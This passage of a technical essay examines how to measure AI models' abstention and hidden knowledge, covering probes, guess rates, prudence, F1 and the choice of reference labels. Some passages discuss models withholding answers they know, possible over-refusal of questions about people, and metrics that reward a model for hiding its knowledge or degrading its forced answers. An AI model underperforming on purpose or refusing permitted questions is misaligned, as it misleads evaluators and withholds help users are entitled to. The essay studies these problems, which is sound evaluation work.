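Asking a question repeatedly doesn't expose a guess that the model makes every time. If it replies "Paris" whenever someone asks where an obscure French painter was born, it will be right eight times out of eight for every painter born there. A reverse question can help, because a model that guessed the city is unlikely to name the painter from a description that includes the birthplace. This is an advantage of WikiProfile's requirement that the model succeed in both directions, though the requirement also excludes facts that a model has learned in only one direction.

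Leaked test questions cause a similar problem. A model trained on a published question and its answer can repeat the answer without being able to use the fact elsewhere. Rewording the question may reveal this. Leaks are less of a problem for WikiProfile's encoding tests, which are meant to detect text the model has seen. But if developers train on WikiProfile's direct and reverse questions, passing them will no longer show that a model can recall a fact in an unfamiliar context.

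A model can also fail a test by withholding what it knows. In BeQu, GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, but for at most 16 of 100 subjects in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that it was deliberately declining to discuss people, possibly because of its safety training. If so, these were policy refusals, and an evaluator would be wrong to record the people as unknown. The evidence is only suggestive, because people were also the weakest category for the two other models compared. Asking the model directly about the 32 people, with no option to decline, could help settle this. An empty list also doesn't always indicate caution, since the same model invented facts about 22 of 100 things that don't exist.

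Calderon and colleagues leave withheld answers out of the grade, which is the number of correct answers divided by the number of correct and incorrect ones. A model that declines seven times and answers correctly once therefore scores 100%. This separates knowledge from willingness to answer, but in that case the label depends on a single reply. Such cases were rare because the prompt asked for only the answer. If a model gave no gradable answer to either wording of a question, the researchers excluded the fact. This removed 1–4% of the facts for most models, including any on which the model consistently declined to answer. An evaluator of abstention needs labels for those facts most.

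## Do a model's internal states show knowledge that its answers do not?

If a model always declines to state a fact, questioning it can't show whether it knows the fact, so some researchers examine the model's internal states. As a language model processes text, each layer turns every word into a long list of numbers, called activations or hidden states, and the last layer's numbers determine the next word. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict something, such as whether an answer is correct.

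To build a probe, researchers run questions with right and wrong answers through the model and record the activations at one point, often the last word. Without changing the model, they fit a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. If the probe also separates right from wrong answers to new questions, the activations contain information about correctness, whether or not the model uses it in its replies. The method requires access to the activations, so most of the experiments use small open models.

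### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define how well a model knows a fact by how well a score ranks possible answers to a question about it:

*K* = pairs in which the right answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

If the question has several wordings, *K* is the average over them. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, such as its probability of generating the answer or of replying "correct" when shown the question and the answer. An internal score can also use the model's activations, as a probe does. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal score gives a significantly higher average *K* than every external score.

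In one real case, the researchers asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Two of the six candidate answers were right and four were wrong, which gives 2 × 4 = 8 pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

| Candidate | Right? | Probability of generating it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
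| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| ***K*** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The model's probability of generating each answer puts "Volvo" above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so *K* is 3/8. When the model judges the candidates, "Volvo Buses" scores higher than three wrong answers and "Volvo" higher than two, so *K* is 5/8. "Volvo Buses" also ties with "BMW Group", but ties don't count. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, so *K* is 1.

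However, the probe gives "Volvo Buses" a score of only 0.465. A system that answered only when the score was above 0.5 would abstain, even though *K* is perfect. *K* compares different answers to the same question, while deciding whether to abstain requires a cut-off that works across questions.

### Right answers that never appeared

The full study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, which have unambiguous answers that are hard to guess. For each question, three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each gave their most likely answer and then 1,000 more with some randomness. Another language model graded the answers. If a model's answers didn't include the known answer, the researchers added it. They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions.

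The probe gave a higher *K* than every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. The average relative gap was 40%, which would raise a *K* of 0.50 to 0.70. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. The best external score was always the model's own judgement of a candidate answer, so the models could recognise some answers that they were unlikely to produce.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one although the model had never generated it. The share falls to 7.2% if we count only the cases where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1%.

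Part of this result could come from how the names were written. The right answers in the probe's training data all matched a database's wording, and the answers the researchers added came from the same database, so the probe may have learned to favour names in that form. This is unlikely to explain the whole result, because common wrong answers such as "BMW" are also in standard form. Adding wrong names from the same database would test this explanation.

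Calderon and colleagues, whose WikiProfile test used Wikipedia passages to elicit facts, offer another explanation. They suggest that the right prompt or context might bring out knowledge that seems accessible only through a model's internals. *Inside-Out* used one wording per question and asked for only the answer. Sampling 1,000 times from one prompt shows how the replies vary by chance, but not what a different prompt would produce. A direct test would give the same models a suitable passage for each fact they never generated. If they then stated the facts, an evaluator wouldn't need a probe to show that the models had the knowledge.

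### When the output already contains the information

A model's output probabilities can also contain information that its replies don't show. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model replied "yes" every time. A probe ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one in 96% of pairs. This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it seems, because the difference between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" ranked 89% of pairs correctly. The model always replied "yes" because its score for "yes" was higher than its score for "no" even when the conclusion was invalid.

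Moving the cut-off, which requires no access to the activations, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the output scores was less than one percentage point. On a maze task too long for the model, the output scores and the probe were both close to chance, at 54% and 58%, so the probe didn't find knowledge on every task.

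These were yes-or-no questions, and producing a name is harder than choosing between two words. Still, a model that never abstains may have output probabilities that separate the questions it can answer from those it can't. An evaluator should compare a probe with those probabilities before concluding that the model's knowledge is hidden.

### Information about the model or about the question?

Researchers can also predict whether a model will answer correctly before it proposes an answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions, then trained the model to predict from the question alone the share that would be correct, which they called P(IK), for "I know". They adjusted the whole model as well as adding a new output, so this was more than a probe.

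On new trivia questions, the largest version had an AUROC of 0.864. This is the chance that a question the model usually gets right has a higher prediction than one it usually gets wrong. Without further training, the AUROC was 0.93 for arithmetic, but 0.62 for school mathematics problems and 0.61 for completing stories. The predictions also changed with context. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the predicted chance that the model knew the answer was 18%. It rose to 78% when the prompt included an article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

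A probe can get a high AUROC just by detecting which topics are hard for the model. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions about capitals right and 10 of 100 about record labels. A probe that gives every question about capitals the same high score, and every question about record labels the same low score, has an AUROC of 0.85. Its scores don't show which capitals the model knows. *K* avoids this problem because it compares only answers to the same question.

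*Masked by Consensus* (2026) defines privileged knowledge as information about correctness that is specific to a model's own states. To test for it, researchers can train a second probe on another model's activations for the same questions and check whether it predicts the first model's errors equally well. Kadavath and colleagues had made a related comparison between two models trained on different text, using the 1,476 trivia questions that only one of the two answered correctly. One model's average P(IK) was 46% for the questions that only it got right and 41% for those that only the other got right. The other model's corresponding averages were 48% and 41%. The predictions therefore contained a little information specific to each model.

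A probe may also learn information that is visible in the answer itself. In tests of freely written answers, Villuri and colleagues found that ten features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined 412 answers in which the model hadn't stated a result after 48 tokens (words or parts of words). A probe predicted whether the eventual result would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.641 for a classifier based on the words so far. Only 45 of these answers were wrong, so the estimates are rough. When answers to different questions were compared, the hidden states did not beat every predictor based on the visible text, although some signal remained when two answers to the same question were compared.

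The choice of training examples affects which shortcut a probe can learn. Gekhman and colleagues point out that if the wrong answers are ones the model would never give, the probe may learn to detect unlikely answers. If researchers instead use the model's own answers, most right ones come from questions it knows and most wrong ones from questions it doesn't, so the probe may learn to recognise known questions rather than right answers. Gekhman and colleagues therefore trained their probe on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, using questions the model had answered correctly. They didn't test whether the other two ways of choosing examples would have failed.

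For abstention, a developer wants a probe that recognises questions the model knows the answers to, provided it isn't just recognising easy topics. A probe may also need retraining for each kind of question. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) found in *Correctness Is a Direction* that probe weights that worked for school science questions failed on questions about common misconceptions.

### Familiar names

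Some internal signals indicate whether a model recognises a name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied two Gemma 2 models using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many separate features, few of which are active at once. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

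One feature was active mainly on known names such as LeBron James, and another on unknown ones such as "Wilson Brown" or the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The researchers changed the strength of these features while the smaller model's chat version answered 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model abstain almost every time, and removing it made the model abstain much less often. Strengthening the "known" feature made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

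The same intervention, strengthening the "unknown" feature, made the model decline a question about a famous player. It did not erase what the model had learned about him, but it reduced the attention from later parts of the model to his name, which is needed to retrieve facts. The intervention may therefore have made the answer harder to produce as well as making the model more cautious. Because of that possibility, the refusal is not a clear case of over-abstention.

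Recognising a name doesn't mean knowing the fact in question. A model may know a player's team and height but not his birthplace, and the "known" feature would be active whichever of these the question asked for. An evaluator who used that feature as the reference for what the model knows would count an abstention on the birthplace as unnecessary. The researchers also found an uncertainty-related feature that separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73 in an earlier Gemma model.

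### Using a probe to teach abstention

An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, use a probe to choose training examples.

1. The model answers 10,000 trivia questions, and the researchers label each one known or unknown according to whether the answer is right.
2. They train a probe to separate the two groups by their activations.
3. They apply the probe to other questions and keep the 25% farthest from its boundary, where its prediction is clearest.
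4. They train the model to give the correct answer to the questions that the probe classes as known and to say "I don't know" to the rest.

The researchers tested this on two models with about 8 billion parameters. Their main score, out of 100, rewards answering questions that the original model got right and abstaining on those it got wrong. On trivia questions, Qwen3-8B scored 77.6, compared with 75.0 after standard training on questions labelled using a single answer from the model. Another method, which kept only the questions that the model answered correctly in all ten attempts or in none, scored 76.2. Nearly half of the small gain therefore didn't require looking inside the model.

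On questions close to the boundary, the probe's AUROC fell below 0.6, not far above chance. A developer can leave those questions out of training, but an evaluator needs them in the reference because they involve many of the hardest decisions about whether to answer.

The training also made the model withhold many right answers. On questions whose prompts included a passage containing the answer, the original model was right 71.2% of the time and wrong 28.8%. After one version of the training, it was right 55.8% of the time, wrong 9.2%, and abstained on the other 35.0%. If the training didn't otherwise change its answers, about 44% of those it withheld would have been right. When a right answer earns one point and an error loses one, the score rose only from 42.4 to 46.6 per 100 questions.

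### The parts that favour answering

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how models decide whether to answer. Before a model replies, it gives every possible first word a score. The researchers subtract the highest score for a word that begins an abstention from the highest score for any other word. A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. In ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the sign of the margin matched what the model then did 97.6% of the time. The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, but it was still positive for 27% of them.

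To find the parts responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable control to each component of the model. They tuned the controls to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while adding pressure first to switch every component on, then to switch every component off. The components that resisted this pressure, typically about 5% of the total, formed the circuit. Those that promote answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. Strengthening the later components reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised abstentions on answerable ones from 32.0% to 41.5%.

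A small network trained to read the circuit decided correctly whether to answer 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin, and reduced abstentions on answerable questions to 12.7%. A network of the same size that read randomly chosen components achieved only 69.4%. Part of the gain may come from choosing a better cut-off than zero. But the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the cut-off, also rose by 8.2 points, so the circuit contained information that the margin had lost.

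The labels in this experiment, like the fixed labels in *Know2Guess*, record whether a question has an answer, not whether the model knows it. The circuit helps explain why models answer unanswerable questions, but the experiment doesn't show that the circuit can identify gaps in a particular model's knowledge.

### Facts a model cannot produce

Hidden knowledge is a poor reason to fault a model for abstaining. On average, the three models in *Inside-Out* were right 21.2% of the time with their most likely answer. Accuracy rose to 23.7% when the probe chose from the sampled answers, and to 32.0% when the researchers also added the right answer to the list. An evaluator who counted the full 32.0% as known would include about 8 questions in every 100 for which the right answer was available only because someone had supplied it. Unaided, the model would almost certainly get those questions wrong,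 so it does better to abstain.

The judgement changes if the system can get the answer another way. A multiple-choice test lists the right answer, so a model that can recognise it but abstains may be failing to give an answer it could have given. A developer could also build a system that samples many answers and uses a probe to choose among them. Facts that this system could produce would count as within its ability, even if the model alone would have missed them. The evaluator therefore has to judge the whole system, with the prompt, tools and number of attempts it has in use.

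### When the same signal decides and grades

A probe can't serve as an independent reference for a system that already uses it to decide when to abstain. Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right if forced to answer. A probe classifies 70 of the questions as known, and the model would get 50 of those right. The system answers these 70 and abstains on the other 30. If the evaluator uses the same probe as the reference, all 100 decisions count as correct. If the evaluator uses the forced answers instead, only 70 count as correct, because the system gave 20 wrong answers and withheld 10 right ones.

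An and colleagues avoid this by grading against the original model's answers instead of the probe. But they train the probe and grade the result with the same kind of label, which marks a single answer to each question as right or wrong. If a model often guesses correctly on a certain type of question, the probe can learn to class that type as known, and the grading will count the mistake as correct. Their table of outcomes also omits questions that the original model got wrong and the retrained one gets right.

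A second probe trained on the same labels doesn't solve the problem, because both probes may make the same mistakes. The evaluator needs evidence that neither the system nor its probe used, such as repeated forced answers to new questions. If the probe classifies a fact as known but the forced answers are wrong, an encoding test like WikiProfile's could help show whether the model has stored the fact.

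## How should abstention be scored once the reference is chosen?

Once a reference has sorted the questions into known and unknown, a system can err by giving a wrong answer to a question it doesn't know or by over-abstaining on one it does. Metrics differ in how heavily they count each error, and some contain a reference of their own because their formulas rely on an assumption about the questions the system declined.

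### A rate that counts every abstention as ignorance

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of 6,000 short factual questions from law, health, software and other professional fields. The company Artificial Analysis runs it on new models. A grading model marks each reply as correct, partly correct, wrong or not attempted, and the test has three main measures:

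- Accuracy = correct ÷ all questions
- Net score = 100 × (correct − wrong) ÷ all questions
- Hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

The third measure is meant to show how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. "Guess rate" is a clearer name for it here, because "hallucination rate" has so far meant wrong answers as a share of all questions.

Models A and B from the first section each gave 50 right answers and 20 wrong ones and abstained on 30. The published formula treats all 30 withheld answers as unknown, so it gives both models a guess rate of 20 ÷ (20 + 30), or 40%. With forced answers as the reference, A didn't know 25 of the 100 questions and gave wrong answers to 20 of them, a guess rate of 80%. B didn't know 47 and gave wrong answers to 20 of them, a guess rate of 43%. The published formula's 40% is half of A's rate under this reference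 and about 3 points below B's.

An example in the grading instructions shows that an abstention can contain knowledge. A model is asked who proposed a thought experiment in philosophy and replies that it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The reply counts as not attempted, even though Ginet is the right answer. A partly correct answer lowers the guess rate just as an abstention does.

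Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported guess rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) added 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score on the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 67. Its accuracy is 79%, so it answered 12% of the questions wrongly and had a guess rate of about 57%.

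The same arithmetic gives the share of wrong answers for other models, which we can use to calculate their scores under heavier penalties. The last two columns are calculated from rounded figures, so the final one could be off by as much as 10 points.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Guess rate | Net score (penalty 1) | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 | 43 | −29 |
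| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 11% | 54 | 44 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 46 | 42 | 29 |

Fable 5.2 has a higher guess rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers. It got so many questions right that few were left in the denominator of its guess rate. Someone who wants to know how many false statements a model will make should therefore look at the second column of figures instead of the third.

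The net score uses a penalty of 1, which corresponds to a correctness threshold of 0.5. With a penalty of 3, Fable 5.2 and the two Gemini models score almost the same, and with a penalty of 9, Argon scores highest of the four. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* recommends publishing scores at a range of thresholds for this reason. In its example of eight 2024 models on SimpleQA, OpenAI's o1-preview falls from first place to fifth when the penalty rises from 1 to 2. These calculations rescore fixed answers. The AA-Omniscience prompt tells models that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong, but it doesn't state the penalty. Models might answer differently if it did.

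The net score needs no reference for what each model knows, so it is a fair basis for choosing a model to use, but it can't show whether the model abstained on the right questions. Carbon declined or only partly answered about 37% of the questions, so its accuracy if it had to answer all of them could be anywhere from 58% to about 95%. The range for Fable 5.2 is 79% to 88%, so Carbon may know less or more than Fable 5.2. Jackson and colleagues use accuracy to measure the knowledge stored in a model, but every abstention lowers accuracy whether or not the model knew the answer.

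Other tests give a fixed credit for abstaining. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asks for three facts about a person, place or thing. Each correct fact earns one point, and so does declining the whole question. A model therefore gains by declining if it expects to get fewer than one of the three facts right, a threshold of about one third. A program that declined everything would earn a third of the points, before an adjustment for difficulty. The test also counts any refusal as an abstention, so a policy refusal earns the same point as an admission of ignorance.

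### Separate rates for known and unknown questions

Yuqing Yang and colleagues, in *Alignment for Honesty* (2024), proposed two rates that keep the errors apart:

- Prudence = abstentions on unknown questions ÷ all unknown questions
- Over-conservativeness = abstentions on known questions ÷ all known questions

The prudence and over-conservativeness rates are designed for models retrained to admit ignorance. A question counts as known if the model answered it correctly before the retraining. Both rates exclude questions that only the retrained model answers correctly. The honesty score is the average of prudence and 1 minus over-conservativeness.

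An evaluator can compute the same rates with forced answers as the reference. A's prudence is 5 ÷ 25, or 20%, and its over-conservativeness is 25 ÷ 75, or 33%. B's figures are 57% and 6%. The average of prudence and 100% minus over-conservativeness is 43% for A and 76% for B. A system that always abstains gets 50% on this average, and so does one that never abstains, so a system gains nothing from either extreme. Abstaining at random would also get 50% on average. A scores lower than that because it is more likely to abstain on a question it knows than on one it doesn't.

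If no answers are partly correct, prudence is 100% minus the guess rate computed with the same reference. The AA-Omniscience formula therefore measures prudence if we assume that over-conservativeness is zero.

In August 2026, Setiawan tested small models with sound, missing or misleading passages. The experiment uses a version of over-conservativeness called the False Abstention Cost, which covers only questions that a model has shown it can answer. To find them, Setiawan gave each model sound passages and told it to abstain if they were insufficient. The questions it answered correctly form its capability set. The score is the share of that set on which the model abstains under another instruction or with poorer passages.

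| What the model was told or made to do | Answered, sound passages | Cost, sound passages | Cost, two of five passages replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 91.7% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Abstain if the passages are insufficient | 79.3% | 0% | 8.7% |
| Reason about sufficiency first | 78.5% | 5.3% | 11.5% |
| Abstain if the answer conflicts with memory | 33.4% | 49.8% | 55.7% |
| Abstain if a passage contradicts memory | 54.7% | 31.0% | 51.4% |

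The measure has a clear advantage over a raw abstention rate because it doesn't penalize a model for declining questions it would have got wrong. It shows, for example, that the check against memory, which worked best on misleading passages, withheld half of the answers the models could give correctly from sound passages.

The second row is zero by construction because its instruction defines the capability set. Adding the instruction to abstain turned 378 answers into abstentions, and 45.8% of those answers, about 173, had been right. That is roughly 11% of all the right answers that the models gave without the instruction. If Setiawan had built the capability set from the first row instead, the figure in the second row would have been about 11%. The instruction that defines what a model can do should therefore not be one of those being compared. Using a prompt that forbids abstaining to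 define the set would avoid the problem.

### Precision, recall and F1

Altinisik and colleagues treat the choice to answer as a prediction that the question is known. Let *C* be the number of correct answers, *X* the number of wrong ones and *R*⁻ the number of over-abstentions. Then

precision = *C* ÷ (*C* + *X*)

recall = *C* ÷ (*C* + *R*⁻)

Precision is 1 minus selective risk. Recall is the share of known questions that the system answers, so it equals 1 minus over-conservativeness if every correct answer counts as known. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to

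F1 = 2*C* ÷ (2*C* + *X* + *R*⁻)

As in the first section, an abstention counts as unnecessary if the original model had answered correctly. The researchers used these measures to compare ways of making a model more cautious. Knowledge probing retrains the model to abstain on questions it got wrong. Self-consistency samples several answers and abstains if they disagree. Their own method, VeriFY, trains the model to answer, ask itself a related question, answer the original again, and abstain if its two answers conflict. One variant leaves the model's wrong answers in the training text, while another trains the model to imitate only what comes after the last wrong answer.

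The table gives percentages for Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, on TriviaQA. The last column is the score per 100 questions with a penalty of 3, calculated from the counts.

| Version | Correct | Wrong | Over-abstained | Rightly abstained | Precision | Recall | F1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.0 | 22.0 | 0.9 in all | | 77.8 | – | – | 11 |
| Knowledge probing | 64.3 | 6.9 | 13.4 | 15.4 | 90.3 | 82.8 | 86.4 | 44 |
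| Self-consistency | 74.0 | 11.3 | 4.4 | 10.2 | 86.7 | 94.3 | 90.4 | 40 |
| VeriFY, wrong answers left in | 70.5 | 6.6 | 8.0 | 14.9 | 91.5 | 89.8 | 90.6 | 51 |
| VeriFY, wrong answers excluded | 74.7 | 10.0 | 4.5 | 10.8 | 88.2 | 94.3 | 91.2 | 45 |

VeriFY has the best F1, and the counts support the researchers' claim that it loses fewer right answers than knowledge probing for each wrong answer it removes. But F1 and the penalty rank the methods differently. The second variant of VeriFY scores slightly higher on F1, while the first scores 6 points higher with a penalty of 3. Knowledge probing has the worst F1 of the four methods, yet it beats self-consistency when errors are penalised heavily.

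In the simplified formula, *X* and *R*⁻ have the same weight, so F1 counts one wrong answer and one over-abstention as equally bad. The denominator is the number of answers given plus the number of known questions. Answering one more question, with a chance *p* of being right, adds 2*p* to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so F1 rises only if 2*p* is greater than F1 itself. The threshold for answering is therefore half the current F1, which means that a system that knows less should guess more to raise its score. A system with an F1 of 0.9 gains by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 45%, while a system with an F1 of 0.5 gains whenever the chance is above 25%.

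The effect appears on HotpotQA, where the questions were harder for Gemma-2-9B. The original model was right 44.2% of the time when it answered. The version retrained with knowledge probing was right 64.9% of the time, but its recall was only 42.4%, for an F1 of 51.3. If we assume, as Altinisik and colleagues suggest for an upper bound, that every abstention by the original was warranted, its recall is 100% and its F1 is 61.3, higher than the retrained version's. But with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the retrained version scores above zero and the original scores below zero, because more than half of the original's answers are wrong.

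### One model under three references

Prudence, over-conservativeness, recall and F1 all depend on how many of the withheld answers count as known. Suppose an evaluator uses three rules to test whether model A knows the answers to the 30 questions it declined. A strict rule counts an answer as known only if A gives it repeatedly and in every wording, which A does for 12 questions. A second rule forces A to answer each question once, and A gets 25 right. A generous rule requires only one correct answer in any wording or context, and A meets it for 28.

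| Rule for "known" | Withheld answers counted as known | Precision | Recall | F1 | Prudence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every wording, repeatedly | 12 | 71% | 50 ÷ 62 = 81% | 76% | 47% |
| One forced answer | 25 | 71% | 50 ÷ 75 = 67% | 69% | 20% |
| Any wording or context | 28 | 71% | 50 ÷ 78 = 64% | 68% | 9% |

A behaves the same way in every row, so recall falls by 17 points and prudence by 38 only because the evaluator's rule changes. A developer who retrained A and reported a rise in recall from 67% to 81% would appear to have improved it, but changing the rule alone would have produced the same rise.

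The table also applies each rule only to the withheld questions, and treats A as knowing all 50 answers it got right and none of the 20 it got wrong. If 5 of the 50 right answers failed the strict rule, A would have correctly answered 45 of 57 known questions, or 79%. If, under the generous rule, A had learned 6 of the 20 facts it got wrong, it would have correctly answered 50 of 84 known questions, or 60%. An evaluator who uses one of these rules should test the answered questions as well as the withheld ones.

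Repeated forced answers to the same question are still the closest match to what the system was deciding. The other rules are useful for checking how much the conclusion depends on choosing this one.

### When some of the labels are wrong

Even after the evaluator has chosen a rule, tests apply it imperfectly. Suppose a system withholds *m* answers and really knows *k* of them. If the test mislabels a share *f* of the unknown ones as known, and a share *g* of the known ones as unknown, the number labelled known will on average be

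*k*(1 − *g*) + (*m* − *k*)*f*

The same error rates affect models differently because errors in the larger group change the number of answers labelled as known more. Suppose *f* and *g* are both 10%. A knows 25 of its 30 withheld answers, and the test labels about 23 as known. B knows 3 of its 30, but the test labels about 5.4 as known, because it mislabels 2.7 of the 27 unknown answers and misses only 0.3 of the known ones. A's measured recall rises from 67% to 68%, while B's falls from 94% to 90%, so random labelling errors shrink the gap between the models by about 6 points.

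An evaluator who can estimate *f* and *g* can reverse the bias:

*k* = (number labelled known − *f* × *m*) ÷ (1 − *f* − *g*)

For true-or-false questions, *f* is 0.5 and *g* is zero, so A's *k* is (25 − 15) ÷ 0.5 = 20, the same result as the coin-toss correction in the first section. For four-option questions, *f* is 0.25 and *k* is 23.3. The correction becomes unreliable as *f* + *g* approaches 1, because it divides by a very small number, which magnifies any error in the estimates.

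To estimate the two rates, the evaluator must audit the labels by retesting a random sample of the questions more thoroughly, for example with 100 forced answers each instead of one. The sample should come from the questions that the model being scored declined to answer, since lucky guesses may be more common for one model than for another.

If the audit is too small to estimate both rates, the evaluator can still bound the result. Suppose 10 of 100 audited labels are wrong. The true error rate could plausibly be as high as 17%, or about 5 of A's 30 labels. If all five errors were in the same direction, A would know between 20 and 30 of its withheld answers, and its recall would be between 63% and 71%. This range assumes nothing about which labels are wrong, so it is wider than the corrected estimate but harder to dispute.

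Errors in the answer key cause a separate bias. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* cites an audit by Gema and colleagues that found errors in 6.49% of MMLU questions and in 57% of those on virology. A model that declines a question because none of the options is right gets no credit for it. If 6 of the 100 keys used to grade A were wrong, all on questions it had answered, its precision could be anywhere from 63% to 80% instead of 71%. But faulty keys might be more common among the withheld questions, since ambiguity is a good reason to abstain. The overall error rate could then understate the damage to recall.

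Automatic graders add more errors. In *KGHaluBench*, the check on whether a reply describes the right subject agreed with human judgements 79.2% of the time, and the check on individual facts agreed 87.7% of the time. Differences of a few points between models could therefore come from grading errors.

### Comparing models that know different things

A reference based on each model's own knowledge can give a perfect score to a model that knows very little. Suppose model F knows the answers to 10 of 100 questions, gives those and declines the rest. Model G knows 90, gives 88 and declines the other 2. Of the 10 questions G doesn't know, it answers 5 wrongly and declines 5.

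| | Model F | Model G |
|---|---|---|
| Guess rate | 0% | 42% |
| Prudence | 100% | 50% |
| Recall | 100% | 98% |
| F1 | 100% | 96% |
| Abstentions, if every question counts as answerable | 90 | 7 |
| Net score, penalty 1 | 10 | 83 |

F makes no mistakes about its own knowledge, and the first four rows correctly show this. But almost anyone would prefer to use G. Real leaderboards contain models that resemble F. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a guess rate of 8%, the third-lowest on the current AA-Omniscience leaderboard. Before the October update, Artificial Analysis listed another small model, MiniCPM5-1B, as the lowest at 1%.

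A low guess rate doesn't mean that a model's answers are reliable. In the original 2025 results, Jackson and colleagues placed Claude 4.5 Haiku among the models with lower knowledge and higher reliability. It had a guess rate of 26% and an accuracy of 16%, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Of its answers that were clearly right or wrong, 58% were wrong.

Using each model's own knowledge as the reference also rewards a model for hiding what it knows. Suppose A had given wrong answers when forced to answer the 25 questions it had declined despite knowing the answers. All its abstentions would then look warranted, its recall would rise from 67% to 100%, and its prudence from 20% to 60%. This could happen without any intent to deceive, because training a model to maximise this recall can succeed by making its forced answers worse. A model that learns new facts without changing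 its behaviour also gets a lower score. If A learned the answers to the other five questions it had declined, its recall would fall from 67% to 63% (50 ÷ 80).

A shared reference prevents all of this. If every question counts as answerable, F can't improve its score by knowing less. But F then has 90 over-abstentions, and unless it learns more, it can reduce them only by making up answers. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* treats defining a reference for what each model should know as an open problem. For now, it suggests grouping questions by observable features such as difficulty or subject, and using fixed labels only where the task itself is unanswerable.

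Altinisik and colleagues limit their metric to methods built on the same model, so the known questions are the same for every version. This is the safest use of a reference based on a model's own knowledge. When the models differ, one partial remedy is to compare over-abstention only on questions both models know, and guessing only on questions neither knows. Model A knows 75 of the 100 questions and model B knows 53, so they share at least 28. This gives both models the same test, but it drops the questions only one of them knows.

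The other remedy is to adjust for general caution, as Setiawan does. Phi-4-mini looked safer than two other small models, Llama and Qwen, because it answered fewer of the questions with misleading passages. But it also answered only 61.6% of the questions with sound passages, against 71.6% for Llama and 69.3% for Qwen. Setiawan divided each model's answer rate on misleading passages by its rate on sound ones, which gave 48.7% for Phi, 48.0% for Qwen and 51.1% for Llama. Most of Phi's apparent advantage came from answering less often regardless of passage quality. The adjustment is rough because caution may not reduce both rates in the same proportion.

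### What an evaluator should report

Two models can have the same number of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions but differ in how many questions they get right when forced to answer. The most useful addition to a published result is therefore forced accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right when it may not abstain. Readers can use it with the other counts to work out how many right answers the model withheld, provided that forcing it to answer doesn't change its other answers.

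The report should give the rule for "known", including the question wordings, the number of attempts, the model settings, the tools and the grading method. It should give the threshold for answering separately, because a model can count as knowing an answer that it gets right in most attempts and still be right to abstain when the penalty for a wrong answer is high.

If the evaluator has enough repeated answers to estimate the chance of being right, adding up the expected points lost to over-abstentions is more informative than counting them. With a penalty of 3, withholding an answer that has a 95% chance of being right loses 0.8 points on average, while withholding one with a 76% chance loses 0.04, but a count treats the two as equal.

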